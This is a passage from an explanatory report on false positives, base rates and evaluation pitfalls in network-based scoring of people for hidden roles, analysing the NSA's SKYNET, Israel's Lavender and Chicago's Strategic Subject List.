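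Jonas and Harper also describe a real search, which Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint, ran after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He looked for people in the United States whose characteristics, including ethnicity and religion, he thought might suggest ties to terrorism. His list had 1,200 people, five of whom were hijackers. Jonas and Harper call this a false positive rate of over 99%, but they mean the share of people on the list who were not hijackers. The list's precision was 0.4%, and the false positive rate in the usual sense, the share of all non-hijackers who were put on the list, was about 0.0004%.

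Asher made the list after the attack, when the hijackers' identities and methods were known, so it doesn't show what he could have found beforehand. Even with that advantage, an investigator would have had to check 240 people on the list for each hijacker, although hijackers were about 66,000 times as common there as in the general population.

Jonas and Harper do support following links from known suspects, which they call "pulling the strings". In late August 2001, US officials were looking for two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, whose calls to Yemen the NSA had overheard. The FBI gave the search for al-Mihdhar to a single agent as a routine lead. Yet al-Hazmi's name and address were in the San Diego telephone directory, and the hijackers shared homes, contact details and payment cards. One had booked his ticket with the frequent-flyer number of Mohamed Atta,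 another hijacker. Jonas and Harper concede that these connections are easier to see in hindsight.

The arithmetic supports their distinction. Suppose one in 20 of a known plotter's close contacts is also involved. Further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 500 would then raise the probability for one of these contacts to 96%. The same evidence would raise it to only 5% for someone picked from the whole city. The evidence must be separate from the contact with the plotter, which the analyst has already used to select these people.

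Two years later, a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reached a similar conclusion. Its report, *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), states that automated identification of terrorists, by data mining or any other known method, is "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". The committee cited the conflict with privacy and the poor quality of much of the data, and warned that even well-managed programs are likely to produce many false positives. It also found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the programs then in use. The report's chapter *Scoping the Issue* (2008) adds that, however much of the sorting is automatic, analysts will inevitably examine some innocent people's data.

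According to the committee's appendix *Data Mining and Information Fusion* (2008), pattern searches are likely to bring minimal benefits when there are neither past examples to learn from nor a known person or event to start from. Combining more kinds of behaviour can make these searches worse, because an innocent person's combination becomes more likely to look unusual. The technique is better suited to baggage screening. Many travellers pack forbidden items, sometimes by accident, so a program has plenty of examples to learn from, and an officer can open a bag to check the result. The committee also expected searches that start from a known suspect to be very useful.

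### Correcting scores with the network

Jensen and colleagues had already replied to earlier versions of the false-alarm argument. These computer scientists received funding for their work from the defence agency that ran Total Information Awareness, but said they were not defending any particular system. They argued that critics had imagined an unrealistically simple program that considers each person in isolation, gives a yes-or-no answer, and runs only once.

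Their alternative gives each person a score based on that person's own characteristics, so that officials can rank people and decide how far down the list to go. It then replaces each score with an average:

new score of *i* = (own score + sum of contacts' scores) / (1 + number of contacts)

Averaging each person's score with their contacts' scores is related to guilt-by-association scoring but needs no seeds. An innocent person with an unusually high score will probably have low-scoring contacts, who lower the average, while a role-holder with an unusually low score may have high-scoring contacts who raise it.

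Jensen and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data with 1,000 clusters of five people, which could represent families, groups of friends or terrorist cells. Each cluster had a 2% chance of consisting entirely of role-holders and otherwise had none, which gives about 100 role-holders among 5,000 people. Each person started four ties, each with a 50% chance of staying inside the cluster. Each person's first score was drawn at random, with an average of 0 for ordinary people and 1.5 for role-holders, and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups.

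The averaged scores had higher recall at any given false positive rate. A rough calculation from these settings shows why. A typical person has about seven contacts, counting the ties that others start, and three of them are in the same cluster. A role-holder's new score averages their own score with those of their seven contacts. Half of these eight scores come from role-holders, so the average is typically 0.75. That is half the original gap between role-holders and others, but averaging eight scores also cuts the standard deviation from 1 to about 0.35. The gap therefore grows from 1.5 to about 2.1 standard deviations, which raises the AUC from about 0.86 to 0.93.

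The next table shows the same calculation for the simulation and the city of couriers. Each has 100 role-holders, and the threshold is set to catch 50 of them.

| Scores used | Wrongly flagged among 5,000 people | Wrongly flagged among one million people |
|---|---|---|
| First scores | about 330 | about 67,000 |
| Averaged with contacts' scores | about 80 | about 17,000 |

Averaging removes about three-quarters of the false alarms in both cases. Precision rises from 13% to 38% in the simulation but only from 0.07% to 0.3% in the city, because the simulation's base rate is 200 times higher. Jensen and colleagues write that, even by extremely high estimates, fewer than one in 10,000 people in the United States are potential terrorists. Their method considerably improves a weak test, but a search for such a rare group would also need a much stronger first test.

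They also showed a version of the program that fetches less data. It first collects only basic information about everyone and scores everyone on it. It then fetches the ties of the 2% of people with the highest scores, fetches the ties of their contacts, and recalculates the scores of both groups. Everyone else keeps their first score. This version needed complete records on only about 10% of people and was moderately accurate, though less accurate than when the program used everyone's ties.

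The ties also help find role-holders the first test missed. With the simulation's settings, only about a quarter of role-holders would be in the top 2%, but about three-quarters of the five-person cells would have at least one member there, through whom the program could find the others. This saves data, but 10% of the US population at the time was nearly 30 million people. Starting with a smaller group would reduce that number but miss more cells.

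### Where the simulation's conditions fail

One of the conditions Jensen and colleagues list for their approach to work is that role-holders have ties to each other, which a lone terrorist lacks. If role-holders had the usual number of contacts but none with each other, averaging would mix one high score with about eight ordinary ones. By the same rough calculation, the AUC would fall to about 0.64, well below the 0.86 of the first scores. So a program that averaged scores would be worse than one that ignored the network at finding a lone attacker, or couriers who speak only to a dispatcher.

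The method also requires the first test's errors to be unrelated to the ties. Jensen and colleagues call this assumption "almost certainly false for many specific cases", because people in a cluster share characteristics other than the role. Suppose that frequent trips to a certain country raise a person's first score by 1.5, and that 1% of innocent families make such trips to visit relatives. Among a million people in groups of five, 20 groups are cells of couriers and about 2,000 are families that make these trips. Averaging removes isolated errors but not errors that a whole family shares, so the averaged scores cannot separate these families from the cells, and entire innocent families can stay near the top of the list.

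Jensen and colleagues recommend basing the first test on characteristics known to be unrelated to the ties. Homophily can make these hard to find.

Finally, people must not be able to avoid leaving the records that the program uses. Terrorists could stop phoning each other, use false identities, or contact large numbers of innocent people to hide their real associates. Taipale's *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007) argues that avoidance can also reveal people. British forces hunting the IRA, for example, often watched the side roads near a roadblock for drivers who turned off. This works when the watchers know what avoidance looks like, but a courier who stops using the phone resembles the many innocent people who rarely make calls.

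### Screening in stages

Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, testified to a US Senate committee a month after Jonas and Harper published their paper. He accepted the basic arithmetic. In his example, a 99.9% accurate test for 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people flags 2,997 of them and about 300,000 other people. But he thought it naive to assume that an agency would run one test on one database and act against everyone flagged.

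Taipale answered that programs could make up for the shortage of past attacks by learning to recognise more common activities that may precede one, such as identity theft, money transfers and buying weapons. This is only a partial answer because, although there are plenty of examples of identity theft to learn from, most identity thieves are not terrorists. A program that detects identity theft well would still need other evidence to find the few who are.

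To deal with the false alarms, he proposed screening people in stages. Each stage examines only the people the previous stage flagged and collects more information about them. An agency might first look for frequent-flyer accounts that several people share, then check which are connected to a suspect, for example through a phone number that known terrorists have used.

The table shows how this could work in the city of couriers. Each stage passes 90% of the remaining couriers, and the first stage also passes 5% of innocent people. The third column assumes that the later stages pass 1% of the remaining innocent people. The fourth assumes that they pass half, because whatever caused false positives in the first stage also causes them in the later ones.

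| After stage | Couriers remaining | Others remaining, unrelated errors | Others remaining, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 81 | 500 | 25,000 |
| 3 | 73 | 5 | 12,500 |

Staged screening can overcome a very low base rate when the tests' errors are unrelated, with precision reaching 94%, but precision is only 0.6% when the errors are shared. Three tests that all rely on the same circle of contacts would share most of their errors. A phone record followed by a bank record and a witness might have less related errors, provided that the witness isn't repeating what the police already suspect.

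Screening in stages makes evidence cheaper and less intrusive to gather, because only a small group goes through the most demanding checks, but the total strength of evidence needed stays the same. Each stage also misses some couriers, though Taipale points out that investigators can find some of them by following the ties of the people they identify.

Taipale cites Senator's *Multi-Stage Classification* (2005) as research on models in which screening people in stages and using the links between them greatly reduced false positives while missing almost nobody. He acknowledges that only research on real systems could show whether the remaining drawbacks are acceptable. He also wants agencies to use the results only as a reason to investigate further, never as proof of guilt.

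The two sides partly agree. Senator (2009), in *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications*, defends such programs but says that a match should lead only to closer analysis by a person. He adds that starting from people already known to be risky is often the most effective method, much as Jonas and Harper recommend. The two sides still disagree, mainly about whether searching a whole population is ever a sensible first stage. Taipale thinks it can be, because any improvement over choosing people at random helps an agency decide where to send its limited staff. But Asher's list did far better than chance and still contained 239 other people for every hijacker.

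### How strong the evidence has to be

A low base rate doesn't make a role impossible to detect. It determines how strong the evidence must be before a given action is reasonable:

required likelihood ratio = odds needed for the action / odds before the evidence

The table gives the required ratio for three starting groups. The last group uses the invented figure of one in 20 from the earlier example.

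| Starting group | Base rate | To reach 1% | To reach 50% | To reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population of a Western country, over one year | 3 in 100 million | 340,000 | 33 million | 630 million |
| The city of couriers | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 190,000 |
| Close contacts of a known plotter | 1 in 20 | Already above 1% | 19 | 360 |

The certainty needed depends on what will happen to the person. Taipale mentions a 1971 case in which a US court accepted a profile for selecting airline passengers to search, although only 6% of those selected were armed. A 6% chance that someone is armed would be a very poor basis for arresting them.

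The base-rate objection is decisive against a program that searches a whole population for a rare role, relies on contacts alone, and leads directly to detention or an attack. In the city, being 95% sure requires a likelihood ratio of 190,000. One contact provides a ratio of 500, and further contacts from the same circle add little. Even very low error rates may not be enough. In *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism*, McKendrick (2019) supports well-regulated prediction but calculates that the NSA's courier detector, with a reported false positive rate of 0.008%, would have wrongly flagged about 15,000 people in Pakistan.

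The objection is much weaker when a flag leads only to a quick, discreet check and a mistaken flag does the person no lasting harm. The program at the start of this section flags 1,050 people to find 50 couriers, so the police would check 21 people for each courier, which they might reasonably accept. At Sageman's base rate, the same false positive rate would mean more than 33,000 checks for each terrorist. No agency could sensibly do that, so it would have to start with a much smaller group or a far better test.

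The check must also use evidence other than the contact that produced the flag. If an officer looks into a flagged person, sees that they often phone Anton, and treats this as confirmation, the probability is still about 5%.

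## Three systems that labelled people, and their errors

The US National Security Agency, the Israeli military and the Chicago police have each used a program that scored people for a hidden role or risk, and error figures are public for all three. The NSA's courier detector missed about half of the known couriers in a test, Israel's Lavender was reportedly wrong about one in ten of the people it marked, and Chicago's list missed more than 99% of the city's homicide victims. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that Chicago's program was the worst of the three.

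### SKYNET: couriers in Pakistan

The NSA used SKYNET to search for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The main source is the agency's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of top-secret slides that Edward Snowden leaked. The analysts had records for about 55 million phone identifiers that had been seen in Pakistan but never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. They described each phone by 80 features of its calls and movements, such as how many different cell towers it used. A second presentation, which The Intercept describes, mentions frequent changes of SIM card or handset, phones that only receive calls, overnight trips, and whom a traveller calls on arrival.

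The analysts noted that they worked "without using any call chaining techniques from known selectors" (phone identifiers). A phone could therefore score highly without any tie to a known courier if its owner used it as couriers did.

The labels came from seven phones that the NSA attributed to couriers. The analysts assumed that phones picked at random in Pakistan did not belong to couriers, which is nearly always true because couriers are rare. Their first method averaged the known couriers' features and looked for phones close to that average. They then tried a random forest. To test each method, they held back each of the seven phones in turn, trained the program without it, and compared its score with those of 100,000 random phones.

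The analysts had only seven examples, so they looked for more. They searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns.

| Method | Training cases | False positive rate when half the couriers are missed | Already targeted phones in top 500 | Already targeted phones in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 50% | 0.64 expected | 0.13 expected |
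| Closeness to the average courier | Seven couriers | 20% | Not given | Not given |
| Random forest | Seven couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest | Seven couriers and numbers from reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

Applied to all 55 million identifiers, a false positive rate of 0.18% means about 99,000 phones, and 0.008% means about 4,400. (McKendrick's figure of 15,000 applies the lower rate to Pakistan's whole population.)

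### What a test on seven couriers can show

The analysts set the threshold so that it missed half of the couriers, which with seven phones must mean roughly three or four. What matters is how many other couriers the same threshold would catch. If it caught three of the seven, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the recall *p* at which catching three or more would happen only 2.5% of the time:

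sum over *k* = 3 to 7 of (7 choose *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(7−*k*) = 0.025

This gives a lower limit of about 10%, and the matching calculation gives an upper limit of 82%. If the threshold caught four, the interval runs from 18% to 90%. The detector might therefore have found anywhere from about 10% to 90% of the couriers.

Even this wide range is valid only if the seven phones were a random sample of couriers' phones. But they were the ones the NSA already knew about, and the slides sort them into two groups, for "local" and "remote" communications. If couriers in the same group had similar habits, a held-back phone would be easier to recognise than the phone of a courier in another ring.

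The false positive rate rests on more data, but 0.008% of 100,000 phones is only eight. The 95% confidence interval for that count is about 3.5 to 16, equivalent to 1,900 to 8,700 falsely flagged phones among the full 55 million. The result also depends on which ordinary phones the analysts use for comparison. Their averaging method did much worse when tested against phones that had stayed in the region than it had in earlier experiments.

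Calculating precision requires knowing how many courier phones existed. If there were 100, then with 4,400 false positives, precision would be 0.2% at 10% recall and 2% at 90% recall. The uncertainty about recall greatly affects how many couriers the NSA would miss, but in either case almost no one flagged would be a courier.

The analysts also reported the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1/rank over the held-back couriers. A courier ranked first counts as 1 and one ranked tenth as 0.1. The random forest scored 1/9.9 with the original seven cases. The reciprocals for seven couriers would then add up to 0.71, so none of them can have ranked first. Adding the numbers from reports lowered the score to 1/14, even though it cut the false positive rate by more than 95%. The extra cases apparently made the typical courier easier to find and the easiest ones slightly harder.

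### Checking the detector against existing targets

The analysts also ran the detector on all 55 million identifiers and counted how many of the top scorers were already "tasked", meaning that the NSA was targeting them for surveillance. Six of the top 100 were, 46 times as many as random selection would produce. The analysts took this as a hopeful sign that the detector worked outside the test.

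This result is reasonable evidence that the scores were not random, but it is partly circular as evidence that the detector found couriers. Analysts decide whom to target using clues such as travel and calls, and the detector scores phones on travel and calls. If the NSA wrongly suspected people who often travelled between Peshawar and Lahore, a detector that gave the same people high scores would appear to succeed. The phone numbers taken from intelligence reports as training cases add to the problem, since the NSA was probably already targeting some of them, and the slides do not mention removing them before counting.

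A targeted phone also did not necessarily belong to a courier. The expected figure of 0.64 in 500 implies that the NSA was targeting about one phone in 780, or some 70,000 phones across the whole search. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list of top hits included members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The other 94 phones in the top 100 could have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to lorry drivers, and the count doesn't show which.

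### The case of Ahmad Zaidan

According to the slides, the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan. Zaidan was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His slide gives a terrorist watch-list number and describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera.

Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and his work required travel and contact with militants. Letters found in bin Laden's compound support his account. In one from August 2010, bin Laden told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a documentary and said he did not want Zaidan to interview his family. A group would deal this way with a journalist it found useful, but hardly with a courier.

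Zaidan's phone may well have moved like a courier's, as the detector found, but it would be a mistake to infer his role from that resemblance. SKYNET probably did not create the label, because the watch-list number suggests that the government already had a file on him. If that file was based on his travel and contacts, it and the detector's result rested on the same evidence. The NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to explain the listing.

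Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made the best-known technical criticism. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports his objection that there are very few known terrorists to learn from and that a test is worthless if it reuses the training records. He later told SC Magazine that the random forest is a good algorithm, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

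His point about the small, unrepresentative sample is hard to answer. His point about reusing records applies only in part, because the analysts held back each courier in turn. That point would still matter if they trained and tested on the same ordinary phones. A random forest can learn to recognise phones it has seen, which would make the measured false positive rate too low. The slides do not show whether the analysts did this.

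Ball's criticism appeared amid reports linking SKYNET to drone strikes in Pakistan, and that link is much less certain. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes that the journalist Martin Robbins questioned whether SKYNET's output was a basis for choosing targets at all. The article considers it more likely that people weighed such analysis as one of several sources. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was not talking about SKYNET specifically.

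Zaidan sued the US government, arguing that SKYNET had led officials to put him on a kill list. In *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia assumed that Zaidan's name was on a SKYNET list but found the rest of the claim speculative. Zaidan had not identified anyone on that list whom the United States had attacked. The ruling concerned only whether he could sue, so it did not clear him or establish how officials used the scores. No public evidence shows that a SKYNET score led directly to a killing.

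### Lavender: suspected militants in Gaza

The reports about Lavender connect scores to killings much more directly. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with such systems. They described a program that marked suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets.

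*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) is an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about their legal and technical study of Lavender. Drawing on earlier journalism, they say the system's inputs include phone locations, communications records, payments, video surveillance and family relations. Lavender gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and people above a chosen threshold become potential targets.

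Human Rights Watch (2024) found more specific clues in a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Israel's signals intelligence division, Unit 8200. Sariel described a similar "target machine" that could treat people as more suspicious because of their social connections, because they were in a chat group with a suspected militant, or because they repeatedly changed phones or addresses. The first two are forms of guilt by association. People also change phones and addresses when bombing destroys their homes. Nobody outside the military knows how heavily Lavender weights any of these factors.

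The labels were people whom the military already regarded as militants. Human Rights Watch bases its account of the method on a 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of data science and AI, about a tool "for finding new terrorists". It believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which the program has some confirmed cases and a large population whose status is unknown. In a simple version:

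chance that someone with given features is a militant = chance that such a person is a known militant / share of all militants who are known

If 30% of people with certain features are known militants, and the military assumes it has identified half of all militants, the formula estimates that 60% of people with those features are militants. If the military has actually identified three-quarters, the correct figure is 40%. The formula also works only if the known militants are a random sample of all militants. If officers found most of them through phone contacts, the program will give high scores to people with similar contacts and scores that are too low to militants who avoid phones.

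Errors in the training labels would also carry over into the system's results. One of Abraham's sources said the training data had included civil defence workers because the people who built the system used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. A program trained on such cases can correctly find people who resemble them and still be wrong about who fights.

### What "90% accurate" measured

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. Officers knew that it made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases. Ynetnews reports that intelligence staff got that figure by checking a random sample, and that the military approved extensive use of the system after the staff concluded it was 90% accurate. Abraham puts the sample at several hundred people.

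The figure is therefore best read as precision, the share of marked people who the reviewers decided belonged to one of the groups. If it held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. With a sample of 300, the margin of error alone means the number could be anywhere from about 2,600 to 5,200.

A larger sample would have narrowed that range without resolving the main doubts. The program was scored against reviewers' judgement, and if the reviewers relied on the same surveillance as the program, they probably repeated some of its mistakes. The sample also tested affiliation, whereas under the laws of war, whether someone is a lawful target depends largely on what they do. Just Security argues of SKYNET that membership of a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Precision also depends on the threshold. If a commander lowers it to get more targets, a larger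 share of those targets will usually be errors, and the 90% figure will no longer apply.

Some fatal mistakes may not appear in the 10%. In Abraham's investigation, as quoted by Common Dreams, an officer said that when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, the military would bomb that person at home with his family. The officer thought this accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. A reviewer who asked only whether the registered suspect belonged to Hamas would have counted such a case as correct.

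### How officers used the scores, and the military's reply

One of Abraham's sources said that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that he was a man. They did not have to examine why the program had marked him. Another system, Where's Daddy?, alerted them when a marked man entered his family's home, where the military often attacked him. The 10% figure does not include relatives and neighbours killed in those strikes, since they were never on the list.

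The Israeli military rejects much of this account. In a statement in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. It has called the tool a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and says analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) reports that Israel says a human must always approve lethal action and has played the system down as little more than a spreadsheet.

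The description of Lavender as merely a database is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, if that presentation was about Lavender. Abraham's account agrees that people approved every strike, but differs on what they examined before approving. Outsiders cannot settle this without records of how many marked people the officers rejected and on what evidence. If the officers rejected almost nobody, their review added little, whatever the procedure required.

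Later disclosures have revealed more about the results than about how people were scored. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database of about 47,000 people whom the military considered active in the two armed wings. By May 2025, it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, while Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths, six times as many. The military said the figures were incorrect. The ratio does not measure Lavender's precision, because the deaths include bystanders and people killed for reasons unrelated to any list.

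A June 2026 study by Woodcock and Rehak concluded that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of international humanitarian law. In September, the documentary *Naza*, by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor, presented soldiers' accounts of the military's targeting methods. No one has published an independent test of Lavender.

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that error rates are secondary, and that AI mattered because it produced targets fast enough for bombing on a scale the old procedures could not sustain. The military reported striking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. The article is a polemic that attributes genocidal intent to Israel's leaders, but the arithmetic here doesn't depend on that claim. If a program halves the share of mistaken targets but quadruples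 the number of strikes, the number of mistaken targets doubles.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The Chicago police began their Strategic Subject List as a pilot in 2013. Unlike the other two systems, it scored people on their risk of becoming a homicide victim. The 2013 model used arrest records to link people whom the police had arrested together, then scored each person by their links to earlier homicide victims, either directly or through one other person. It put 426 people on the list.

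Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the research organisation RAND evaluated the pilot in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). The list named 426 people. In the year after it came out, 405 people were killed in Chicago, three of whom were on the list. Recall (3/405) and precision (3/426) were therefore both 0.7%.

The list was still much better than chance. In a city of 2.7 million, about 0.015% of people were homicide victims that year, so people on the list were about 47 times as likely to be killed as the average resident. With only three deaths, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 140. The average resident is also a weak benchmark, because many young men with several arrests have a raised risk of being shot, and a list based on arrests alone might have done nearly as well.

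Police protection doesn't explain the list's low precision. If the programme had prevented killings of people on the list, some accurate predictions would have looked false. But the RAND researchers compared the city's homicide numbers with the earlier trend and found that the programme had no effect. They also matched people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and found that those on the list were neither more nor less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide.

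The matched comparison did find one difference: people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that officers, who had received little guidance on how to use the list, may have used it to look for suspects. If so, they were treating people listed as likely victims as likely offenders. Judging the list by how many of its members the police had arrested would also be circular, as it was when the NSA counted phones it was already targeting.

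The police replied that RAND had studied an early version and that later ones were much better. In May 2016, the New York Times reported their claim that more than 70% of the people shot in the city that year had been on the list. But the list had also become much longer. Data the city released in 2017 contained scores for 398,684 people, equivalent to about 15% of Chicago's population. If the claim referred to everyone with a score, people on the list were about five times as likely to be shot as a random resident, compared with 47 times as likely to be killed in the pilot. In that case, much of the increase in recall would come from the list's length.

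The later version also moved away from association, and the city's description of its eight inputs did not mention co-arrest ties. Among the inputs were age at latest arrest, previous shootings or assaults in which the person was the victim, and arrests for violence, weapons and drugs.

The police stopped using the list and its successor in November 2019. In an advisory the following January, the city's Inspector General criticised the scores as unreliable, found that the department had not properly trained officers to use them, and objected that the models could penalise people for arrests that never led to a conviction. A co-arrest tie has the same weakness, because it records whom the police arrested together, whether or not either person had committed a crime.

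### Gun violence as contagion

Co-arrest ties may still contain information about shootings, despite the pilot's poor results. Ben Green, Thibaut Horel and Andrew Papachristos (2017) studied these ties in *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence in Chicago, 2006 to 2014*. Their network contained 138,163 people connected through arrests. Of these, 9,773 were shot, some more than once, in 11,123 shootings.

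They modelled shootings in the way that epidemiologists might model an infection:

*i*'s risk at time *t* = background risk + sum over earlier victims *j* near *i* of (closeness of *i* and *j*) × (effect that fades with time)

The model then attributed 63.1% of the shootings to contagion from an earlier victim and the rest to the background risk. Victims in the contagion group were shot an average of 125 days after the person who had "infected" them. Predictions that combined contagion with demographic information did better than predictions from either alone.

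The timing is evidence against the simplest rival explanation, that the people in a network are alike only in having a dangerous way of life. If that were so, there would be no reason for one shooting to follow soon after another. But homophily and shared surroundings can also change with time. A feud could put two friends in danger in the same month even if neither shooting affected the other. The 63.1% is therefore the share of shootings that the model attributes to contagion, and preventing the earlier shootings might prevent a smaller share.

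This result is compatible with RAND's finding that the list contained only three of 405 homicide victims, because the two studies answer different questions. Green and colleagues started from people who had been shot and looked back for an earlier victim nearby in the network. The police had to start from the earlier victims and predict which of their many associates would be shot next. The network had less than one shooting a year for every 100 people, so even someone whose risk had tripled because a friend was shot would have about a 97% chance of getting through the year without being shot.

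Green and his colleagues thought the model could guide prevention, such as offering help to people close to a recent victim. Low precision is acceptable for that purpose, because an unnecessary offer of help does little harm. The model's output does far more harm if officers use it as a list of suspects.

### Comparing the three

| | SKYNET | Lavender | Chicago's 2013 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a high score meant | Uses a phone as known couriers do | Resembles known militants | Has co-arrest ties to homicide victims |
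| Main published result | False positive rate of 0.008% with about half of couriers missed | Precision of about 90% | 3 of 405 homicide victims on the list |
| What served as the truth | Seven phones attributed to couriers | Reviewers' judgement of a sample | Homicide records |
| What remains unknown | Precision | Recall | How the list compares with one based on arrests alone |
| Known or reported use | Finding phones to investigate | Choosing people to bomb | Directing police attention |

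Ranking these systems by their published figures would be misleading. If Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million people, its false positive rate was about 0.17%, almost the same as the 0.18% of SKYNET's first random forest. At that rate, SKYNET's model would have flagged 99,000 phones in Pakistan, nearly all belonging to people who were not couriers. Lavender's reported precision is much higher mainly because members of armed groups are far more common in Gaza than al-Qaeda couriers are in Pakistan.

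In all three cases, people could easily take the score to measure something it did not. SKYNET measured how a phone moved, but the slide about its top scorer labelled him a member of al-Qaeda. Lavender estimated affiliation, but officers reportedly treated that estimate as sufficient grounds for an attack. Chicago's model estimated a person's risk of being killed, but the police may have used it to find killers.

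The three systems used association differently. SKYNET compared patterns of behaviour and did not require a tie to a known courier. Lavender apparently combined personal connections with many other signals, while Chicago's pilot depended directly on ties. Chicago's scores remained unreliable after the ties were removed from its model, and SKYNET ranked a journalist at the top even without call chaining.

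Chicago's list has the worst headline figure partly because outside researchers could count the people it had missed. The city records a homicide whether or not the police had ever suspected the victim. SKYNET's analysts could count misses only among seven couriers they already knew. Lavender's reviewers reportedly sampled only people the program had marked, so they could not have found anyone it had missed.

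## How to measure the errors

No official record lists every courier or organiser the way Chicago's records list every homicide. An evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as proof that someone holds the role, whom to test the program on, and which errors to count. Poor choices usually make a program look better than it is.

### Labels that do not rest on the ties

If investigators assigned the test labels based on the same contacts that the program uses, the test measures only whether the program agrees with the investigators.

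Suppose a group of 1,000 people includes 50 couriers. Fifty people in the group often phone Anton, the known courier, and 10 of these callers are couriers themselves. The police label all 50 callers as couriers, and the program flags the same 50. The program's precision and recall are both 100% when measured against the police labels, but 20% when measured against who is actually a courier.

An evaluator can check for circularity by recording the evidence behind each label, then repeating the test using only labels that rest on something other than contacts, such as a seized parcel. A sharp drop in the results suggests that the first test was circular. Reviewers should assign new labels without seeing the program's score or the person's contacts. The labels must also describe the role itself, since a recorded attribute such as gang affiliation can be accurate without identifying the person's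 role.

Outsiders often cannot check the labels used to measure errors. *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Weidele and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Elliptic data on Bitcoin transactions. Elliptic labelled a transaction illicit if whoever controlled the paying addresses (roughly, account numbers) belonged to a category such as scams or ransomware. Its investigators relied partly on rules of thumb. For example, they expected lawful exchanges to combine funds from many addresses in one payment, and criminals to avoid this because it makes them easier to trace. But the models also receive the number of sums each transaction combines, so a model may score better by relearning the investigators' rule. *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity* (Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues, 2026) adds that Elliptic did not release the real-world identities behind the labels, so nobody else can verify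 the labels.

### People without a label

Most people in a network have no label, and this does not prove them innocent. In the Elliptic data, 2% of the 203,769 transactions are labelled illicit, 21% are labelled lawful, and 77% have no label.

Suppose a program flags 100 people, and the police know that 30 of them are couriers and 10 are not. If the evaluator counts the other 60 as innocent, precision is 30%. If the evaluator leaves them out, it is 75%. The true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. The evaluator can estimate it by investigating a random sample of the 60. If four out of 20 turn out to be couriers, there are probably about 12 among the 60, which puts precision at about 42%.

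When a role is rare, counting everyone without a label as innocent hardly affects the false positive rate, because nearly all of them are innocent. It can badly distort precision, though, because a good program will rank undiscovered couriers near the top of its list, and each one will be counted as an error.

### Linked people on both sides of the test

A standard test hides some of the labels, trains the program on the rest, and checks its answers for the hidden ones. Dividing people at random works well if they are unconnected. In a network, a random split may put Anton in the training set and his brother, also a courier, in the test set. The program can then label the brother correctly by recognising the family, which would not help it find a ring the police know nothing about. Evaluators call this leakage because information about the test cases has reached the program during training.

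Šafář and colleagues found leakage of this kind in the Elliptic data after working out what most of its undisclosed features meant. Many of a transaction's features are statistics about its addresses, such as the total bitcoin each has received. These statistics are the same for every transaction that uses the address, and each transaction takes its label from the paying address. When an address appears in both the training and test sets, a model can classify its transactions correctly by matching these statistics.

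Some researchers recommend dividing the data so that no address appears in both the training and test sets. For data about people, this means keeping each family, ring or police case in a single set. An evaluator can estimate how much overlap between the sets affects the results by running the test with and without this separation and comparing the two.

Körner and Wrobel (2006) argue that a test set should share linked objects with the training data about as often as the program will meet known objects in use, so complete separation is not always right. A bank that screens new accounts will often find them dealing with mules it has already caught, so its test set should include some accounts like that. Police searching for an unknown ring need a test set that leaves such accounts out.

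### Fewer independent cases than people

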